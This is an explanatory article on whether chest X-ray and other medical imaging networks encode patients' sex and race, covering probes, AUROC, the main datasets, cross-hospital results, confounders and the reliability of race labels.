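# Do medical imaging models encode patients' sex and race?

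## What does it mean for a scan-reading network to encode sex or race?

A medical imaging model is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a scan and outputs a probability for each of several diseases. Much of the research uses chest X-rays, because hospitals take so many of them and two large US collections are open to researchers. Developers usually train these networks on images and diagnoses alone. Even so, researchers can often work out a patient's sex, and the race in the hospital's records, from the numbers a network computes on the way to its diagnosis. When they can, they say the network *encodes* sex or race.

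This is not very surprising for sex, since a radiologist can often tell a woman's chest X-ray from a man's. Race is more surprising. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists with over ten years' experience of chest imaging to judge the sex, age and race of the patients behind 480 X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex and barely better than guessing on race. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, point out that a radiologist who checks a network's output typically has no racial data and cannot see race in the image, so they would not notice if the network acted on race and made more mistakes with one group. Whether any network does act on race is a separate question from whether it encodes race, and is harder to answer.

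### From pixels to a probability

Many of the studies use a network called DenseNet-121. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, compared it with three other designs and found that it gave the best results. They used images of 320 by 320 pixels, so each X-ray enters the network as 102,400 brightness values. Those values pass through 121 layers of simple arithmetic, each working on the output of the layers before it. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns. The arithmetic depends on about 7 million adjustable numbers, called weights, according to *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021).

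All the layers except the last make up the *backbone*, which turns the X-ray into a list of 1,024 numbers called the *representation* (also called an embedding, or latent features). *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can simply look up whether a network is using a patient's race, because these numbers aren't labelled.

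The *final layer* turns the representation, its only input, into diagnoses. It has a separate set of 1,024 weights for each disease. It multiplies each number in the representation by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total s into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. With 14 outputs, the final layer has only 14,350 of the network's 7 million weights, but these determine how much each number in the representation counts towards each disease.

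Training sets the weights. They may start out random, or they may come from a network that someone has already trained on everyday photographs, which is how the developers of *CheXNet* (2017), an early pneumonia detector, began. The training program then runs X-rays through the network and compares each probability p with the label y, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. The penalty for a wrong answer is

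L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If the patient has the disease and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the network gives it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. The program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the total penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly, in both the backbone and the final layer, to lower it. Irvin and colleagues did this in batches of 16 images and went through the whole collection three times. The penalty formula doesn't include sex or race, so training on disease labels doesn't directly favor encoding them in the representation or leaving them out.

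Because it was impractical to have radiologists re-read hundreds of thousands of X-rays, Irvin and colleagues wrote software that labels each X-ray by searching its original written report for 14 entries: twelve abnormalities, "support devices" such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding" for a clear X-ray. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) later compared the software's labels with radiologists' using the F1 score, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.92 against radiologists who read the reports but 0.35 against radiologists who looked at the X-rays themselves, though the second comparison covered only 154 cases. A study that tests disease detection on such data therefore mostly measures how well the network reproduces what the software found in the reports.

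A network encodes an attribute such as sex if a *probe*, a small separate classifier, can predict that attribute better than chance from the network's representation of a scan alone. Applying this definition requires a way to compare the probe's performance with chance.

### Ranking patients and drawing a line

The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but a count of pairs gives the same number. Suppose a network scores five patients for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs:

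| Patient | Has an effusion? | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 |
| B | no | 0.60 |
| C | yes | 0.40 |
| D | no | 0.30 |
| E | no | 0.10 |

Pairing each patient who has an effusion with each who does not gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the patient with the effusion scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Patient A outscores B, D and E, and patient C outscores D and E but not B, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A network that scored patients at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.0.

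Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this interpretation of the measure to radiologists. In their example, a reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The reader scored 2,642 points across the 2,958 possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan, an AUROC of 0.89.

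A probe's AUROC is calculated the same way. If the probe predicts whether a patient is female, its AUROC is the chance that it scores a random woman above a random man. For race, which has several categories, researchers usually compare one category at a time against the rest. Papers in this field often report two kinds of AUROC side by side, one for how well a network detects disease and one for how well a probe predicts sex or race.

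To turn the ranking into decisions, a clinic has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the network flags a patient. With a threshold of 0.5 in the table, the network flags A and B. It catches one of the two patients with an effusion, a *true positive rate* of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the three without, a *false positive rate* of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches C too, which raises the true positive rate to 100% and leaves the false positive rate at 33%. Raising it to 0.7 reduces the false positive rate to 0%, but the network misses C. Changing the threshold doesn't change the AUROC, which is 0.83 in all three cases.

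This is why two groups can have the same AUROC but different error rates. Glocker and colleagues tested a network's "no finding" output on X-rays from Boston, using a single threshold for all patients that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. The AUROC was 0.85 for both White and Black patients, but the false positive rate was 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients. A false positive here means that the network classified an X-ray as clear when it was not labelled as clear, an error that researchers call *underdiagnosis*. When they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and how common disease was, the rates became 20% and 21%. A gap in error rates affects patients whatever its cause, but the gap alone isn't enough to identify that cause.

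### Readable, used, unequal

People who worry about race in imaging models may have any of three claims in mind. *Encoding* means that a probe can read the attribute from the network's representation. *Dependence* means that removing the attribute's signal from the representation would change the disease prediction. A *subgroup gap* means that the network performs better for some patients than for others. It takes separate evidence to show that a network encodes race, that race affects its diagnoses, and that this effect harms one group.

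Suppose a network encodes sex but doesn't use it to diagnose effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Its representation has only two numbers: f, which is 1 if there is fluid and 0 if there is none, and b, which is 1 if breast tissue casts a shadow and 0 if it does not. The final layer computes a score for effusion, s = 4f + 0b − 2. A patient with fluid gets s = 2, a probability of 0.88, whatever the value of b. A probe could predict sex from b with few mistakes, but deleting b would not change any diagnosis. The number b might be left over from the network's initial weights.

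Real representations are rarely so tidy. Glocker and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which points on a sheet of paper differ in colour and shape. Telling blue from orange requires both coordinates, as does telling crosses from circles, but the two tasks combine the coordinates differently, and a point's shape gives no clue to its colour. A representation could likewise encode sex and disease in exactly the same numbers without either giving information about the other. A successful probe is therefore not sufficient to show that a network uses an attribute, though it is necessary, because the final layer cannot use information that the representation lacks.

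A subgroup gap can also occur without dependence. Suppose a network's representation is a single number, the amount of visible fluid, and the hospital X-rays most of its women on an old machine that produces grainy pictures. The grain pushes the fluid reading up as often as down, so men and women have the same average reading and there is no average difference to remove. But the women's readings are more scattered, and more of them fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The network catches 90 out of 100 men with an effusion, but only 80 out of 100 women. It wrongly flags 10 out of 100 healthy men and 20 out of 100 healthy women. The women get worse care even though the network doesn't use their sex, and replacing the old X-ray machine would fix the problem.

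Chest X-ray models can encode sex and perform unevenly across racial groups even when their disease predictions seem to depend little on either attribute. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured encoding, use and performance gaps in the same general-purpose models. Probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.94, yet removing the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from sex lowered the AUROC for disease by less than 0.001. Doing the same for race lowered it by 0.0015, while the AUROC for disease differed by an average of 0.069 between the best-served and worst-served racial groups. Some of that gap is chance variation in the smaller groups. The method also removes only linear traces of an attribute, so the models may still use sex or race in subtler ways.

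### CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

Most of the evidence comes from two public datasets, each from a single US hospital. Irvin and colleagues assembled CheXpert from X-rays of inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital in California. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe the patients as people admitted to the emergency department. They labelled the reports with the CheXpert software and another similar tool. The table's shares by sex and race come from Gichoya and colleagues, who counted patients rather than X-rays. Their MIMIC-CXR figures cover 53,073 people.

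| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2002–2017 | 2011–2016 |
| X-rays | 224,316 | 377,110 |
| Patients | 65,240 | 65,379 |
| Female | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| White | 56.2% | 64.1% |
| Black | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Asian | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Race unknown | 28.2% | 15.3% |

Race here means the category that the patient gave or the hospital recorded. Studies often exclude patients who aren't recorded as White, Black or Asian, which substantially changes the proportions. In the samples that Glocker and colleagues used, White patients accounted for 78% of the X-rays from CheXpert and 77% of those from MIMIC-CXR, while Black patients accounted for 7% and 19%. Any result for Black patients in CheXpert, or for Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR, is based on far fewer people than the dataset's total size suggests.

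The groups also differ in ways that have nothing to do with how a network works. In both samples the Black patients were younger on average than the White and Asian patients, by five to eight years in CheXpert and two to five in MIMIC-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of the X-rays of Black patients carried the "no finding" label, against 31% of those of White patients when

Glocker and colleagues give the rate in their text, and the counts in their table work out to 29%. Pleural effusion showed the opposite pattern, at 16% of the X-rays of Black patients and 27% of those of White patients. Race alone therefore improves a guess at the label, so a network that could detect race from the image would benefit from using it in training. Researchers call a feature that stands in for signs of disease a *shortcut*.

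## Can a network trained to do so read sex and race from a scan?

A network can use race as a shortcut only if the scan contains information about race. Researchers can test for such information directly by training a network to predict patients' recorded sex or race instead of a diagnosis. If the network succeeds on patients whose scans it has not seen, the scans contain the information. A failure is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have had too few scans. Neither result shows what a network trained on diagnoses would learn.

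### Sex in the retina, the chest and the knee

An early demonstration used photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several risk factors for heart disease, including sex, which they call gender. About a sixth of the patients came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the rest from EyePACS, a US service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The AUROC for sex was 0.97 in each of two test groups, one of 12,026 other British patients and one of 999 other Americans. Doctors had not previously thought that retinal photographs contained this information.

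To find which parts of the photograph influenced the prediction most, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that also produce a heat map of those regions. Ophthalmologists reviewed 100 images without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Because a heat map shows a location without identifying the feature there, it was still unclear how women's and men's optic discs differ. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) supports the basic result, reporting an AUROC of 0.93 for sex, or 0.95 after averaging over both eyes.

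A network's ability to read sex is much easier to explain in chest X-rays, because breast tissue absorbs some of the X-rays and leaves a pale shadow over the lower lungs. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained DenseNet-121 to predict sex and tested it on 1,000 patients each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The AUROC rounded to 1.00 on both. Their heat maps highlighted breast tissue, which they had expected, and also the shoulder blades.

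In a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, a network trained to identify sex in patients of all ages also scored 1.00, but one trained and tested only on children scored 0.91. This may be partly because young children have no breast tissue to cast a shadow, though the second network also had far fewer X-rays to learn from.

The ability carries over to scans from other hospitals. Ridley, in *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays*, describes networks that a team led by Jason Adleberg at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York trained on 55,174 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They predicted self-reported gender with an AUROC of 0.994 on CheXpert and 0.997 on 100 X-rays from hospitals in New York. The network trained on the National Institutes of Health collection scored 0.98 on 662 X-rays from China, which suggests it had not just learned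 a habit of American radiographers.

A network can also read sex from a knee X-ray. Yi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race*, note that radiologists cannot reliably tell a man's knee from a woman's on an X-ray. Their network did so with an AUROC of 0.99 on patients from the collection it had trained on, and 0.91 on 150 X-rays from two other US centres.

### Race on nine sets of scans

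Before 2022, few researchers had tried to predict race from a scan, partly because radiologists assumed it was impossible. The radiologist Judy Gichoya told Emory University that her profession thinks of itself as "race agnostic", because radiologists don't need to know a patient's race to find a tumour or a broken bone.

Gichoya and colleagues tested that assumption on nine datasets. Three contain chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta, in which 47% of the patients are Black. Three more contain chest CT scans, and the other three cover mammograms, neck X-rays and hand X-rays. For the main chest X-ray experiments they used ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, after finding that other designs did about as well. The network had one output each for Asian, Black and White patients. They split the data by patient so that the network could not do well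 on the test by recognising someone from training.

They then tested each network on held-out patients from its own dataset and on patients from the other two. The table gives the AUROC for each group against the rest.

| Trained on | Tested on | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Emory | Emory | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.988 |
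| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.948 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Emory | 0.914 | 0.983 | 0.975 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| CheXpert | Emory | 0.915 | 0.968 | 0.954 |
| Emory | MIMIC-CXR | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Emory | CheXpert | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.947 |

The last six rows are stronger evidence because they test the networks at different hospitals from the ones where they were trained. Within one hospital, a network might pick up a local quirk, such as a particular machine in a clinic that happens to serve mostly Black patients. A quirk of Atlanta's machines would not help in Boston, yet the networks performed almost as well at the new hospitals. Gichoya and colleagues add that the hospitals behind CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each imaged all their patients in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". That is an assumption, and this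 kind of test would not rule out a habit shared by many US hospitals. Still, the networks were clearly not relying on anything peculiar to one hospital. A different team's network, in *Drop the shortcuts*, reached 0.94 for Asian patients and 0.95 for Black and White patients on chest X-rays.

The lowest figures in the table are for Asian patients at Emory, who made up under 4% of the patients there. A model with an AUROC of 0.91 ranks patients well, but it could not identify the Asian patients with confidence. At a typical threshold, it would correctly flag about 83% of a group and wrongly flag about 17% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, 36 of them Asian, it would flag about 30 Asian patients and 160 others.

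For the other kinds of scan, Gichoya and colleagues had too few Asian patients, so they trained networks to separate Black patients from White ones. The CT network, trained on 512 patients from a US lung cancer screening trial, scored each cross-sectional picture, or slice, separately and had an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging each patient's slice scores raised it to 0.96. With the same averaging, the AUROC was 0.87 on CT scans from Emory and 0.90 on scans from Stanford, although the Stanford set had only 23 Black patients.

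Mammograms gave the weakest result, 0.81 after averaging each woman's images, even though Emory supplied scans of 27,160 women, half of them Black. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study, reported 0.84. Neck X-rays gave 0.91. For hand X-rays, the published article gives 0.87 in one table and 0.91 in another, a difference that could easily be due to chance because the collection had only 691 patients, about a fifth of them used for testing. The breast, neck and hand networks were tested only on patients from the same collections as their training data, so these results are less secure than those for chests.

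Gichoya and colleagues predicted race much less accurately from simpler data than from scans. Using age, sex, diagnoses and body size together, they got an AUROC of about 0.65.

### Weaker results

Two years earlier, Jabbour and colleagues got a much lower figure. They trained a network to identify Black patients among 1,296 people with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital, and it reached an AUROC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Age alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61 in these patients, so they suspected that the network was picking up age and other characteristics that happened to correlate with race.

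Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the earlier network might have performed worse because of a mismatch between the two sets of labels used to train it. Its developers first trained it on the diagnoses in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and then, according to Gichoya and colleagues, tuned its final layers on their own patients. The mismatch may partly explain the gap, but with the same initial training, Jabbour and colleagues still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.96 and obesity with 0.91 in the same patients.

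The small number of patients seems a likelier cause. Only 9% of them were Black, which leaves about 75 Black patients for training and fewer than 25 for the test. The small test set explains the wide interval but not the whole gap, because even the top of the interval is far below 0.98. The small training set could explain the rest. Age prediction was also worse in this hospital, with an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert. The hand X-ray network is evidence against this explanation, because it learned to predict race from fewer than 500 patients. But nearly half of those patients were Black, and a hand is easier to X-ray than the chest of someone in respiratory failure.

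Knee X-rays are another apparent exception. Gichoya and colleagues cite a network for judging osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, which they describe as unable to identify patients' race. The evidence for that is indirect. The network's developers had trained it to predict how much pain patients reported, and Black patients reported more. To check that it was not just relying on race, they adjusted for race, income and education, and found that its scores still predicted pain. This shows that the network had learned something besides race, but not whether a knee X-ray reveals race.

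Yi and colleagues tested that on X-rays from the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Their network separated White patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.98, but this fell to 0.79 on the 150 X-rays from other centres, a much steeper fall than for sex. Some of the original success therefore probably came from peculiarities of the collection. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a US hospital system, used the same collection to show how easily this happens. They trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient abstained from beer or refried beans, and the networks did so with surprising accuracy, even though eating refried beans isn't thought to affect the knee.

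The most serious contrary evidence comes from ultrasound videos of the heart. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on videos of 99,909 patients at Stanford. It predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93 on other Stanford patients and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. For race, the AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai, and a shortage of patients cannot explain these lower figures. A network trained on the same view of the heart at Cedars-Sinai did worse on race, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60.

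Duffy and colleagues then showed that a network can seem to predict race by predicting sex or age. They built training sets in which most of the White patients were men and most of the others were women, and steadily increased the imbalance. With equal numbers of men and women in each group, the AUROC for distinguishing White from non-White patients was 0.57. As the imbalance approached 100%, the AUROC rose to about 0.84, which matched the network's AUROC for predicting sex. Imbalances in age had a similar effect. The researchers suspect that other networks also predict race largely from characteristics that happen to differ between the groups in the data.

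That warning is fair, but it does not fully apply to chest X-rays. For other characteristics to explain an AUROC of 0.98, they would have to be visible in the image and differ greatly between the groups, and the obvious candidates fell far short when Gichoya and colleagues tried them. The scans also differ. A heart ultrasound shows little besides the heart, and Duffy and colleagues note that its standard measurements hardly vary with race. They also shrank each frame to 112 by 112 pixels, a size at which the chest X-ray networks lose some accuracy too. How well a network can predict race evidently depends on the part of the body and the type of scan.

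### What a "race" label records

Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry are easy to confuse. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that arises from how others see a person and how that person identifies. Genetic ancestry refers to the populations a person's ancestors came from, which researchers estimate from DNA. Race and genetic ancestry are only loosely related, and genetic variation is greater within races than between them. The networks in these studies learned to predict a category in a hospital's records. Their success means that something in the image is correlated with that category, but that feature could be inherited or could result from how people live and the care they get. Duffy and colleagues worry that readers will take such results as proof that "race reflects distinct biological features", which they call a dangerous falsehood.

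Ethnicity has a narrow meaning in US official statistics. The 1997 federal standard had five categories for race and, separately, two for ethnicity, "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino" (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025, *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*). The government revised the standard in March 2024, after a debate over whether to merge the two questions. But researchers often use the words more loosely. The "self-reported ethnicity" that Adleberg's team predicted, with an AUROC of 0.83 on 200 New York X-rays, includes groups such as African American and Asian, so it is mostly what other studies call race.

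Hispanic patients are largely missing from the chest X-ray evidence. Banerjee and colleagues excluded patients labelled Hispanic or Latino because some hospitals had no such label and others coded it in different ways. Some Hispanic patients may have remained, because under the older US standard they could also be White, Black or Asian, and a study that uses only race categories counts them in those groups. The published count for CheXpert, Stanford's dataset, puts every patient under White, Black, Asian or unknown, so its Hispanic patients must be somewhere in those four groups. Gichoya and colleagues also left out Native Americans and other groups too small to analyse. The high figures therefore apply to three broad categories, one of which, "Asian", covers people from India to Japan.

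Medical records of patients' race are often wrong or missing. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a survey in which 33% of patients at one New York clinic and 22% at another gave a race or ethnicity that differed from the one on file. A health system in the same city had no race or ethnicity on record for 58% of its 2.5 million patients. Clerks have sometimes filled in race from a patient's surname or appearance, so a label that researchers call self-reported may be a clerk's guess. When researchers compared the records of patients who had stayed at two different hospitals, the recorded race usually matched for White and Black patients but often differed for everyone else.

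Random errors of this kind make race look harder to predict than it is. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the patients recorded as Black would not describe themselves that way, that a fraction *b* of the patients recorded as something else would, and that the errors have nothing to do with how the scans look. If the network's AUROC against the patients' own descriptions is A, then the AUROC that researchers measure against the records is

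M = ½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½).

With a = 10% and b = 2%, even a perfect network would appear to score only 0.94. Since A cannot exceed 1, a measured AUROC of 0.98 implies that a and b add up to no more than 4%. So if the errors were random, the labels that exist in the chest X-ray collections must be fairly accurate. But if a clerk guesses from a patient's appearance, the errors are not random, and if the scan reflects some of the same traits, the network may match the clerk's guess more closely than the patient's own answer.

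Nobody can tell whether a network would do as well on the many CheXpert patients whose race is unknown. Wrong labels do more harm when researchers compare how well a network diagnoses each group, because putting patients in the wrong group makes the groups look more alike than they are.

Sex labels have received less scrutiny, perhaps because the networks predict them so well. By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.99 allows at most 2% random error in the labels. But Poplin and colleagues call the label "gender" and Jabbour and colleagues call it "sex", though both used a record with two values that does not distinguish sex at birth from gender identity. Hospitals also record gender identity unreliably, according to Tsalidis and colleagues. The results don't show how these networks would score transgender or intersex patients.

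### Few tests outside the United States

Every race result for chest X-rays in this section comes from US hospitals and uses US categories. Few studies have tested whether a network can predict ethnicity elsewhere, and the clearest is the retinal study. Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict both sex and ethnicity, and measured how well its ethnicity predictions matched the records with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 among the British patients and 0.75 among the Americans.

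Kappa is useful here because 90% of the British patients were White, so a network that called everyone White would be right 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0. If the network assigned each group about as often as it occurred, a kappa of 0.60 corresponds to being right about 93% of the time, which is a real but modest signal. UK Biobank used one model of camera, so the signal probably doesn't come from differences in equipment. Most of the American patients were Hispanic, and that study treated Hispanic as a category alongside White, Black and Asian. Its result is therefore some evidence that a network can identify Hispanic patients, a group the chest X-ray studies left out, at least from images of the eye.

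Researchers in other countries have mostly studied sex and age. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2021), a study from Taiwan, used chest X-rays of 47,060 healthy adults. *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination* (Çatak, Ocak and Çolak, 2026), from Ankara University, used X-rays of the hand and wrist. *Lost in Translation* (2026) comes closer to an international test. Its researchers trained networks on US chest X-rays to predict sex, age or race, and assembled seven datasets from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam for outside testing. Sex and age carry over easily to other countries, but the race categories (Asian, Black, White, and Hispanic or Latino) do not, because almost everyone in a Japanese or Vietnamese dataset would be classed as Asian, leaving the network no groups to distinguish.

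A proper test would need the categories that people use locally. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) used such categories for its 1,054 chest X-rays, of which 63% were of Chinese patients, 27% of Malay patients and 6% of Indian patients. A US hospital would probably record all three groups as Asian. The investigators assigned the categories by looking at the patients, so a network trained on these labels would learn to predict how a patient looked to an investigator.

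## What in the image reveals a patient's race?

Networks can predict race from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of about 0.98, but nobody has fully explained which features they use. The candidates include body build, disease, age, bone density, and the way a hospital takes and processes its X-rays. Researchers can test a candidate by trying to predict race from it without the image, which suggests how much it could contribute. They can also remove it from the images, or compare only patients who are alike in that respect, and see whether a network can still predict race.

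### Body build, disease and age

Gichoya and colleagues tried both approaches with body-mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. If one racial group were heavier on average, a network could guess race from the amount of soft tissue around the chest. In the early version of the study, Banerjee and colleagues fitted a formula to the records of 25,000 patients from CheXpert and tested it on 7,515 others. BMI alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55. They then sorted patients from Emory into four bands, from underweight to obese, and the image network's AUROC was at least 0.92 in every band.

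Disease might also reveal race, because some conditions are more common in some racial groups and many of them show on a chest X-ray. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier to predict race using only the 14 labels attached to each X-ray. The best result was 0.61, for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. A network trained and tested only on X-rays labeled "no finding" did about as well as one trained on the whole collection.

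They also compared age groups, because discrimination and hardship damage health over a lifetime and a network might detect the accumulated damage. If so, race should be easier to predict in older patients, but it was not. For Black patients, the AUROC was 0.95 in those under 20 and 0.93 in those over 80, though the youngest group was small.

| Candidate | AUROC from the candidate alone | Network's AUROC among similar patients |
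|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Breast density (mammograms) | 0.54 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | – |
| Age | – | 0.85–0.96 |
| Sex | – | 0.91–0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.65 | – |

The figures in the last column for breast density, age and sex come from Banerjee and colleagues. The lowest figure for age, 0.85, is for Asian patients under 20. The training data included only 20 X-rays from this group.

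One result does not fit this pattern. A summary table in the published article gives an AUROC of 0.75 for Black patients after training on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of disease. The article's main text doesn't discuss this value, and the early version of the study doesn't include the experiment. At face value, the fall from at least 0.94 to 0.75 means the network had relied heavily on differences in disease.

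Two other results make that unlikely. The disease labels alone gave no more than 0.61, and the network trained only on "no finding" X-rays, which don't differ in labelled disease, still reached 0.95 for Black patients. A smaller training set may be the cause instead. Researchers usually give every group the same mix of diseases by discarding patients until the proportions match, and a network trained on fewer patients predicts race less well. If Gichoya and colleagues balanced their data that way, they would have needed to train a second network on an equally small but unbalanced sample to separate the two effects. Until someone runs that comparison, disease may account for more of the signal than the other tests suggest.

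### Clipping, filtering and cropping

Bone absorbs more X-rays than soft tissue, so it looks white. Earlier studies found that Black Americans have denser bones on average than White Americans, which might make their ribs and spines look brighter. To remove that cue, the researchers clipped the images by reducing every pixel brighter than 60% of the maximum to 60%, which turned the brightest areas a uniform grey. Networks trained on clipped images still identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. The networks can therefore identify these patients without the brightness of dense bone. They could still use the size and outline of the bones, which clipping mostly preserves, and the researchers had no way to check how much bone remained visible.

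Filtering separates coarse features from fine ones. A calculation called the Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, some of which vary slowly across the picture while others repeat every few pixels. The researchers drew a circle around the centre of the transform, where the broad patterns lie. They then deleted either everything outside the circle (a *low-pass filter*), which leaves a blur, or everything inside it (a *high-pass filter*), which leaves only fine texture and edges. They converted the result back into a picture and trained a new network on such pictures.

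The low-pass networks did well until the circle was only about 10 units across, which leaves only patterns that repeat about five times or fewer across the image. The high-pass networks did well even when the researchers deleted a circle 100 units across, which removes every pattern that repeats fewer than about 50 times. The team's radiologists could no longer tell that these pictures were X-rays.

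In a further test, Banerjee and colleagues kept only one narrow band of patterns at a time. The AUROC for White patients was between 0.84 and 0.87 for five of the six bands and 0.75 for the finest. When they instead deleted one band and kept the rest, the AUROC was 0.90 or 0.91, whichever band they deleted. Much of the same information about race is therefore available at every scale.

The signal could still be related to anatomy. A sharp edge, such as the border of a rib, contributes to wave patterns of every size, so a high-pass filter leaves a trace of it in the pixel values, though the trace may be too faint for a person to see.

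Shrinking the images gave a similar result. The AUROC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels or more, about 0.91 at 80 by 80 and about 0.79 at 32 by 32. It was still 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 by 4, a size that can show little except overall exposure and the bulk of the body. Adding noise to the test images reduced the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. But those networks had learned from clean images, so some of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar look of the test images rather than from missing information.

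To find out where the signal lies, the researchers divided each MIMIC-CXR image into a grid of nine squares. For each position in the grid, they trained a network on that square alone, enlarged to full size. The table shows each network's AUROC for distinguishing White patients from all others, arranged like the squares in the image.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
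| **Middle** | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| **Bottom** | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

When they instead blacked out one square and kept the other eight, the AUROC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. The model therefore does not depend on the marker that radiographers place near a corner of the image. The published article describes the result from a single square alone as "almost identical" to the result from the whole image in most cases. That is roughly true of the top row, which shows the shoulders and the base of the neck, but not of the bottom row.

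Much of the information about race seems to lie outside the lungs. The researchers used software to separate the lungs from the rest of each X-ray, then tested a network trained on intact X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on the lungs alone, 0.85 to 0.87 on everything except the lungs, and 0.93 to 0.94 on the intact images. The network had not been trained on partial images, just as it had not been trained on noisy ones, so its scores on them probably understate the information in each part.

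Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, avoided that problem by training separate networks on X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs and on X-rays with everything beyond a margin around the lungs blanked out. They trained the networks to predict disease and then used a probe to predict race, so all their AUROCs are far below 0.98. On MIMIC-CXR, the dataset they trained on, neither change made much difference. On CheXpert, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.59 with cropping and to 0.57 with blanking. Some of the information about race that carries over from one hospital to another therefore seems to come from outside the lungs.

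Five radiologists examined heat maps for the networks that predict race and found no consistent pattern. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUROC, but never below 0.67. In chest CT scans, the network predicted race about equally well from slices of the top, middle and bottom of the chest.

### Can many weak clues add up?

Gichoya and colleagues conclude in their abstract that race detection "is not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". They are more cautious in their discussion, where they allow that a combination of features could be partly responsible. This caution is justified because their tests don't rule out that explanation.

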